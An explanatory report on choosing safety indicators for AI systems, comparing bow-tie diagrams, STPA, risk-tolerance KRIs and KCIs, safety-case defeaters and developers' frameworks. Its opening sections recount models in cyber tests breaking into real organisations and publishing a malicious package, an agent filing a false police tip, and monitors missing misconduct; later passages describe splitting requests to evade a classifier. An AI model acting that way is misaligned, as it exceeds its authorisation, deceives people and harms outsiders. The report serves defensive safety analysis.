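The first concerns tests of how well Claude models can break into computers. Each test asked the model to retrieve a piece of secret information from a fictional target. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but it did. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the company and Irregular, which supplied the test environment. Some models looked for their target online and broke into the systems of real organisations. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software. The package stayed there for about an hour,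 and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it.

Anthropic found these incidents in July by reviewing 141,006 test runs, six of which had led to unauthorised access. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which dated from January.

The second case involved a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. *Safe, as They See It* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the model was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page, about an unsolved killing, had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. The model submitted a tip saying it remembered seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. The tip was flagged as spam and never reached investigators.

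Both incidents look obvious in hindsight. The table's bow-tie entries are illustrative, and its last two rows separate what analysts could have known in advance from what they would have struggled to predict.

| | Test machines with internet access | False police tip |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A model attacks computers as a test | An agent works on live websites |
| Top event | The model acts on a system outside the test | The agent submits something to an outsider without permission |
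| Threat | The model looks for its target beyond the test machines | A task takes the agent to a page with a form |
| Preventive barrier | A network block between the test machines and the internet | Software that lets the agent read pages but blocks submissions |
| Degradation factor | Someone sets up the network wrongly | Someone approves a site without checking what its forms do |
| Indicator, with a threshold of one | Trial connections that reach the internet | Submissions to sites that nobody has approved |
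| Knowable beforehand | The tests relied on isolation | Web pages contain forms |
| Hard to predict | A model would publish malware and outside systems would run it | An agent would pretend to be a witness to a killing |

The network indicator doesn't require anyone to predict what the model will do. The prompts said there was no internet access, so the people running the tests were relying on isolation, and they could have checked it by trying to connect from each machine. Anthropic includes such checks among the measures that could have prevented the incidents. Analysts may not have prioritized these checks at the time, because, as Anthropic observes, a test with only fictional targets can appear low-risk.

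Checking the connection would also have been far more efficient than looking for misconduct. Someone who read 1,000 of the 141,006 transcripts, chosen at random, would have had only about a 4% chance of seeing one of the six harmful runs. Trying to connect from the first affected machine would have exposed the fault. Someone also needs to be responsible for the indicator. US Rep. Casar's office asked Anthropic in a follow-up letter whether anyone had seen unexpected outbound traffic before the review, and who was responsible for reading the network logs.

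In the police case, drawing a bow tie might not have helped. Haiku's instructions told it not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. A bow tie with one threat line for each item would still have left out submitting an ordinary form. Blocking all submissions except approved ones would have worked without a complete list of dangerous forms, but it would also have prevented many of the harmless tasks the agent was there to try.

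Brinsa credits a spam filter with stopping the false tip. The filter should not appear on the developer's bow tie as a recovery barrier, because the developer had not arranged for it and could not count on it to catch the next false tip.

### Barriers for unknown causes

Analysts can answer the objection about missing hazards by using STPA first and then transferring its results to the bow tie. Unsafe commands can become threats or degradation factors, and delays can become time limits for barriers. In STPA, analysts ask what each controller wrongly believes, so they might have questioned the belief that the test machines were offline. But Carlucci and colleagues expect different analysts to reach different results from the same documents, so one STPA will not produce a complete list.

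Two teams working separately can estimate how many hazards they have missed. If one team finds 20 hazards, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10, or 30. The teams have found 25 between them, so about 5 are missing. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. It assumes that the teams' discoveries are independent, but teams with the same training probably overlook the same hazards, so the true total is likely to be higher.

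Operators can also define the top event by the loss of control and leave the cause open. "The agent acts on a system it has no permission to use" covers a wrongly connected network, a stolen password and causes that nobody has imagined. "The agent reaches the internet" is too narrow, because an agent can take unauthorised actions even when its internet access is allowed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another incident, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a test by UK AISI, which had deliberately given it internet access.

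The broader definition works only if someone has decided what the agent may use. None of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents specified which systems were part of the exercise. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the task. To count unauthorised actions reliably, an operator would first have had to write down what was authorised, which is Long's boundary problem on a small scale.

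A recovery barrier can respond to the top event whatever caused it, for example by cutting the agent's connection. When Anthropic tested its newer monitors on the incidents, those that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. Monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. A recovery barrier should therefore rely on evidence that does not depend on the agent's account, such as the address of the machine the agent is contacting. It also has to act quickly. The malicious package was online for an hour, and a barrier with a 30-minute delay would still have left it available for half that time.

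### Counting what the diagram does not explain

An operator can sort every incident and near miss by the line of the bow tie it followed, and count those that followed none. This count is an indicator for the claim that the diagram covers the important routes to harm. A single serious event that followed no line is enough to refute that claim.

The same records give a rough estimate of the chance that the next near miss will follow a route nobody has seen. If an operator has recorded 200 near misses, and ten routes appear only once among them, that chance is about 10/200, or 5%. Statisticians call this the Good-Turing estimate. It assumes that the mix of events stays stable, so a new model or a determined attacker would invalidate it, and it doesn't measure how harmful the new route would be.

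Both measures depend on people noticing the events. If detectors cover only the routes on the diagram, an event on another route may leave no record. Anthropic's first search missed a whole set of transcripts involving internet access, and a later search had to cover about 481 million transcripts. Network logs, complaints from outsiders and random checks are useful because they do not depend on anyone having predicted the cause.

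Koopman and Kane hold that a violated safety performance indicator (SPI) reveals a mistake in the safety case. Their view suggests another approach, investigating every violation as a possible gap in the diagram. This could have worked at Moerdijk. Leveson writes that the changed catalyst had already led to similar incidents at other Shell sites, where special conditions prevented an explosion. Each of those incidents contradicted the belief that the catalyst was harmless.

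An investigation can stop at the first plausible cause. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment. By September it had rerun parts of the record with clearer signs that the targets were real, and found that Mythos 5 mostly carried on anyway. It concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. If Anthropic had accepted its first explanation, it might have repaired the network and left out a threat line for a model that ignores signs of real harm.

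### Harm without a top event

*Engineering a Safer World* describes loss of control as a process in which one breach leads to others, with no single decisive moment. Some steps in such a process are still events, such as an agent escaping from its test environment, and a bow tie can have one of them at its centre. The replies above are much weaker for correlated drift and codebase saturation, which involve no event at all. Without a top event, the recovery barriers are never triggered and there are no near misses to sort.

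STPA works better at the analysis stage because it defines a hazard as a state of the system. One hazard Carlucci and colleagues list is that the safeguards no longer match the model's capabilities, which can happen gradually. An STPA shows only that this could happen, so someone still has to measure whether it is happening.

A bow tie with probabilities can detect correlated drift. Suppose four independent controls each miss 10% of harmful changes to a company's code, so one harmful change in 10,000 gets past all of them. If each control's miss rate rises to 15%, about five in 10,000 get through. An alarm set at 20% for each control would not go off, but the risk ratio would be about 5. As with the taxiing aircraft, this works only if staff keep judging the controls against the original standard.

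Carlucci and colleagues recommend several measurements that could show drift earlier, including the number and age of exceptions to the agent's restrictions, the time between an alert and a response, and the number of code changes per reviewer. If an agent's output rises from 100 to 200 changes a day and reviewers still have 20 hours a day to check them, the average review falls from 12 minutes to six. The claim that people review the code carefully then becomes harder to believe, even though nothing has failed.

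A developer can also create an artificial top event. Carlucci and colleagues define loss of control by whether people can still halt or reverse the agent's changes in time, which can be tested directly. Each month, engineers could try to reverse 50 randomly chosen changes within an hour and treat more than a set number of failures as the top event. The drill would detect a gradual loss of the ability to reverse changes, even if nobody knew the cause.

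Codebase saturation could also make the drill unreliable. If the agent wrote the tests that check whether a change has been removed, engineers might record a success when part of the change remains. The same problem affects any SPI whose baseline for normal behaviour comes from code the agent helped write. The developer therefore needs tests that people wrote without the agent's help and that the agent cannot read or edit.

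## How else can AI safety indicators be chosen, and what do developers do now?

Carlucci and colleagues chose their measures of drift, such as the number of code changes per reviewer, without drawing a bow-tie diagram. An operator can also choose indicators by starting from the amount of risk it will accept, the claims in its safety case, or the assumptions behind its design. Each starting point leads to different indicators, even for the same classifier.

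### Starting from a risk tolerance

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) begins with a risk tolerance, a level of risk that the developer commits not to exceed. One example is a chance of no more than 10% per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The developer then translates the tolerance into two kinds of measurement. A key risk indicator (KRI) is a proxy for the level of risk, most often a model's score on dangerous tasks. A key control indicator (KCI) is a proxy for how well the safeguards work, such as the number of times per month that users bypass them (jailbreaking).

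The thresholds for the two indicators form an if-then pair. In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, if a model scores at least 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, the developer must maintain a specified level of security against theft of the model. This is meant to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. The risk tolerance and the capability threshold together determine the minimum level of mitigation the developer must reach.

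Some illustrative numbers show how this works for a classifier. Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000 requests a year for help with serious cyberattacks, and one in 1,000 answers leads to an attack:

*Expected attacks per year = requests × share that get through × chance that an answer leads to an attack*

If the company tolerates 0.01 attacks a year, or roughly a 1% chance of one, the share that gets through can be at most 0.01 / (1,000 × 0.001), or 1%. If a more capable model doubles the chance that an answer leads to an attack, the limit falls to 0.5%, and a classifier that misses 1% is no longer good enough. If a developer can't reach the required level, Campos and colleagues want it to pause development until it can. They observe that few safeguards exist against the gravest risks, so in practice the developer mostly has to adjust the model's capabilities.

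The hardest number to estimate is the chance that an answer leads to an attack. Campos and colleagues suggest structured surveys in which experts judge, for instance, which task a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's odds of success by ten percentage points. They concede that these links between capabilities and risks are still hard to establish. If the experts' estimate is off by a factor of ten, the permitted miss rate will be too.

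Someone also has to choose the tolerance. Campos and colleagues think a regulator should do this, as in aviation, where the American authority limits catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours. When they wrote, no AI developer had explicitly set such a tolerance.

On a bow tie, a KRI would describe the hazard or a threat, and a KCI would describe the barriers. A KCI can also summarise several safeguards in one number. Unlike separate indicators for each barrier, a test of a classifier and a monitor together includes any failures they share, so nobody has to assume that they fail independently. But if the combined figure gets worse, it doesn't show which safeguard has weakened.

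### Starting from the claim

Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023) start from the safety argument and look for reasons to doubt each claim, which safety engineers call defeaters. A defeater may contradict the claim, discredit the evidence, or show that the claim could be false even if the evidence is sound. Laxman and colleagues use a closely related method that begins with experts' doubts about individual claims.

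A safety case might claim that a classifier blocks at least 99% of prohibited requests. A test in which the classifier misses 3% of them would directly contradict that claim. The evidence for the claim would be in doubt if the people who labelled the test cases had often marked prohibited requests as harmless, so the operator could track how often a second reviewer disagrees with the labels.

The third kind of defeater is easier to overlook. The tests could be sound and the classifier could perform exactly as measured, but some requests might never reach it, perhaps because a new product connects to the model by another route. If 2% of prohibited requests bypass the classifier and it misses 1% of the others, the share that gets through is:

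*0.02 + (0.98 × 0.01) = 0.0298, or about 3%*

The classifier's own miss rate would stay at 1%. A better indicator for this defeater is the share of answered requests that have no classifier score, which the operator can measure without knowing which requests were harmful.

This approach can produce a very long list, since almost every sentence of a safety case has several possible defeaters. The list is also unranked. It would present the 2% bypass alongside minor doubts about paperwork, whereas a bow tie with probabilities would show that the bypass triples the number of harmful requests that get through. The approach also produces no indicators for kinds of harm that the safety case makes no claim about.

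### Starting from the assumptions

Leveson, who developed the theory behind STPA, proposes monitoring the assumptions on which the design rests. Engineers write down what they assumed when they judged the system safe, then check whether it is still true. An assumption may have been wrong from the start or become wrong when the system or its surroundings change.

In Leveson's approach, shaping actions help keep an assumption true, and hedging actions prepare for the possibility that it fails. Signposts are future events that should prompt people to reconsider their safeguards. Between signposts, people check the assumptions directly.

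A classifier that judges one request at a time relies on the assumption that a harmful request looks harmful on its own. A user could get around the classifier by splitting a prohibited task into five innocent-looking questions. The classifier would correctly pass each question, so its miss rate would be zero, but the user would still get the whole answer. To check the assumption, the operator could have reviewers read all of an account's requests together and count the accounts whose requests add up to something prohibited. A shaping action would be to give the classifier the whole conversation. A hedging action would be a procedure for suspending accounts that the reviewers find. A signpost would be the launch of a feature that lets the chatbot remember earlier conversations, because it makes splitting a task easier.

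Signposts are useful because they don't depend on failures or statistics. At Moerdijk, the change in the catalyst's composition could have been a signpost for repeating the old tests, long before any reaction occurred. But someone would first have had to write down the assumption that the catalyst could be safely heated with ethylbenzene, and people rarely write down assumptions that nobody questions.

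### Four sets of indicators for one classifier

The table compares the three approaches with a bow tie for the claim that the classifier blocks at least 99% of prohibited requests. The indicators are illustrative.

| Starting point | Indicators | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Barriers on a bow tie | Miss rate on seeded tests; share of cases that both the classifier and the next barrier miss | Harm by a route that nobody drew |
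| Risk tolerance | The model's score on dangerous tasks (KRI); successful jailbreaks per month (KCI) | The reason why safeguards became less effective |
| Claim | Answered requests with no classifier score; reviewers' disagreement about test labels | Harm that no claim mentions |
| Assumptions | Accounts whose requests add up to a prohibited task; share of requests in languages absent from the tests | Beliefs that nobody recognised as assumptions |

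The differences between the indicators matter most when the classifier still works as well as before. If the company releases a more capable model, the KRI is the only indicator in the table that responds directly. If a new product bypasses the classifier, the share of unscored requests rises immediately, but the monthly count of jailbreaks rises only if someone examines the unscored traffic. If users learn to split their requests, the account reviews may be the only warning.

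When the classifier gets worse, the seeded tests show the decline most clearly, and the bow tie shows which other barriers remain behind it. The number of successful jailbreaks might rise too, but it also depends on how many people try. A month with 20 successful jailbreaks in 2,000 attempts and a month with 40 in 4,000 both have a 1% failure rate, but the second produces twice as many harmful answers. The operator therefore needs both the count and the rate.

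### What company frameworks contain

Many leading AI developers publish a safety framework, a policy that describes how the company identifies and limits catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. Overall scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%.

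The assessment covers KRIs and KCIs under risk analysis and evaluation. In the table, the peer ceiling is the score a company would get if it matched the best framework on each criterion.

| Part of the assessment | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation, including KRIs and KCIs | 17% | 39% |

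Risk analysis has the lowest ceiling of the four subjects, so companies can learn less about it from one another. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance can follow precedents from other industries, while risk analysis for AI may need practices that are still in development.

All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. This undermines Campos and colleagues' method at its first step, because a company that has not said how much risk it accepts cannot calculate how good its safeguards must be. Most companies also scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for important actions, including pausing development.

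The scores measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. They also show whether a commitment exists, not whether it is a good one. The criteria come from Campos and colleagues' framework, so a company that manages risk well by another method could score badly. Campos and Papadatos helped write both the framework paper and the paper that scores companies against it.

Vague thresholds have legal consequences too. Stelling and colleagues note that California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. A regulator could show much more easily that a developer broke a promise to keep a miss rate below 1% than a promise to keep risk acceptable.

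Passages from two of the 2025 frameworks each leave out part of the chain from measurement to claim. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of the companies' policies, quotes Anthropic's commitment to develop an "affirmative case" that identifies the main risks from models with misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels. The quoted commitment calls for an argument but names no measurement that would refute it. In Google DeepMind's passage, the company's governance bodies review and approve a response plan when a model reaches an "alert threshold". The threshold works like a KRI, but the passage does not specify how effective the safeguards must be once a model reaches it.

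### OpenAI's limits on training

OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, go further by proposing that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

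*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news article by 卜, sets out the main requirements of OpenAI's safety guidelines for AI training. The documentation must cover alignment training, model containment and real-time monitoring. A member of another team looks for flaws in the argument, assesses the risk independently and writes a dissent report, to which the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the training run.

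Writing the dissent report resembles searching for defeaters, and each weakness it identifies could become an indicator. For example, if the report's writer doubts that the test machines are isolated, the team could count how many trial connections get out of them. In 卜's account, the team has to answer the report but does not have to turn the writer's doubts into measurements.

Under the guidelines, training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time. The developer also needs a plan for pausing all affected runs at once if a new finding, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the safety case. This requirement is the closest the guidelines come to Koopman and Kane's idea that an indicator can refute a claim, but it depends on someone recognising that the finding matters, whereas a safety performance indicator (SPI) has a threshold that the operator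 chose in advance.

Two other OpenAI publications contain figures. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) appeared in August, after a security incident involving Hugging Face and early evidence that a model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, described safeguards for research, internal use and public release. The November figures below come from a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

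| Published | Condition or measurement | Limit | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | Time from the monitoring system surfacing a concern to an alert | 30 minutes, as an aim | None stated |
| August | Time to show that a highest-priority alert is false | 30 minutes | OpenAI expects the safety, security and research teams to pause the activity |
| September | Time to acknowledge a high-priority alert | A set period | Training pauses automatically |
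| November | A model in training reaches the internet | Any detected case | Work stops automatically |
| November | Time to halt a research model's output after an instruction | 35 seconds | None stated |

The 35-second limit is much like the performance standard for an offshore valve that must close within 30 seconds. An inspector could give the instruction, time the response, and record the share of drills that meet the limit. The August rule for highest-priority alerts is also well designed, because the activity is supposed to stop unless staff can show that the alert is false.

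The slowest steps come before the stop instruction. If an alert takes 30 minutes and staff need another 30 to decide, an agent can keep acting for an hour before anyone tells it to stop. That hour starts when the monitoring system surfaces a concern, which may be after the activity began. Automatic stops avoid the wait for human judgement, but they suit only conditions that software can recognise with confidence, such as a connection to the internet.

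None of the limits in the table concerns how much misconduct the monitor misses. A monitor that never raised an alert would meet every deadline for responding to alerts. The September guidelines call for monitoring with high recall, meaning that it catches a large share of known types of misconduct, but they give no figure. To support a claim about the monitor, the developer would also need its catch rate on seeded cases of misconduct and a threshold below which training stops.

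OpenAI's response to Astra used half of a KRI–KCI pair. On 7 August, the company determined that the model might have critical hacking abilities, and then required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, not only during training and evaluation. A capability reading thus led to a stricter control, as Campos and colleagues recommend. But the requirement only covers which activity must be monitored and doesn't set a minimum for how well the monitors must work.

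OpenAI did stop reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and in August its largest planned run was still on hold. It also estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored, which gives staff a reason to reduce coverage later. An indicator for coverage could reveal that kind of practical drift.

The company's broader commitments are less precise. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, writes that the company will slow or stop work on systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard when going ahead would pose an "unacceptable safety risk". He does not say how anyone would measure that risk, and he calls on governments to develop shared standards for slowing or stopping. Until such standards exist, the decision rests largely on the judgement of a few senior people. Unlike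 a threshold, a veto lets a leader stop a run because of a danger nobody has an indicator for, but outsiders cannot predict when a leader will use it.

### Can a safety case wait until the model is finished?

Safety-assurance researchers have criticised AI safety cases for starting too late. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI safety case writers have borrowed the term from industries such as aviation but left out many of the methods. In those industries, engineers begin the safety case early in development and maintain it until they retire the system. Writers of published AI cases mostly focus on the decision to deploy a finished model, and argue that it is safe because tests have not found dangerous behaviour.

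Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft engines. Engineers test an engine before release, for example against bird strikes, but it is safe mainly because of decisions made throughout its design, so a successful test is only one part of the argument for its safety. For a language model, earlier decisions could include what to leave out of the training data, or whether to adopt an architecture that makes the model's reasoning harder to read.

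This affects the choice of indicators, because a case about a finished model will mostly contain test scores, which are available only after the important decisions have been made. A case that began earlier could include indicators of the training process. According to 卜, OpenAI's guidelines call for agents that find and repair flawed training environments, in which a model can earn high scores without doing the task properly. A developer could track the share of environments in which reviewers still find such flaws, and could measure this before the model had learned to exploit them.

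Feakins and colleagues also find faults in the arguments. One published example links evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, without explaining why the evidence is sufficient. If a test score used as an indicator for such a claim got worse, a reader could not tell how much worse it would have to be before the claim failed. Feakins and colleagues warn that a safety case written only to confirm a decision becomes "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise.

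OpenAI's September guidelines address part of this criticism, because they apply during training and require a dissenting view. However, the documentation requirement is for reinforcement learning runs, which come after a model's initial training. Feakins and colleagues object to dividing a safety case by stage, since decisions at one stage affect the others. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is closer to the approach they criticise. Its risk assessments apply to released models and, in some cases, to models the company uses internally.

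AI developers have a reasonable defence, because some late testing is unavoidable. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* argues that traditional safety cases rely on engineers knowing what they have designed, whereas people discover many of a model's abilities only after training. A company that builds a product on another firm's model also may not control when that model changes. These are reasons to add tests after training, but they don't justify leaving out the earlier decisions. The paper proposes updating the safety case throughout a system's life, with claims linked to live measurements.

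*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) offers three categories that help sort these disagreements: problems that lack a scientific answer, conflicts with established risk management, and failures to apply accepted methods. The missing catch rate for monitors looks like a failure to apply accepted methods, since a developer could choose a figure and test against it now. How that catch rate relates to the chance of a catastrophe is still an unanswered scientific question.

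### Risk models and safety cases

Touzet and colleagues argue that a risk model should inform a safety case, not be replaced by it. They use "risk model" to mean a set of scenarios that lead from a hazard to harm, with estimates of each one's likelihood and severity. A safety case argues for a conclusion, so its writers need not describe every route to harm or calculate the probability of each. Feakins and colleagues, who come from the safety-assurance tradition, also hold that risk management should underpin the safety case.

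Touzet and colleagues found that the nuclear, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine sectors all combine probabilities with firm guarantees against unacceptable events. They suggest that AI developers should build the risk models, independent experts should audit them, and regulators should compare the results with a tolerance set in advance. Firm guarantees are harder to provide, because nobody can yet prove how a large trained model will behave. An engineered barrier can sometimes provide one, as a fixed list of acne treatments does.

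The chatbot example from the start of this section shows why a safety case needs the risk model. After the company switched to the more capable model, the claim that the chatbot's classifier blocks 99% of requests for help with serious cyberattacks could still be true and pass every test. The company would need the risk model to see that 99% was no longer enough.
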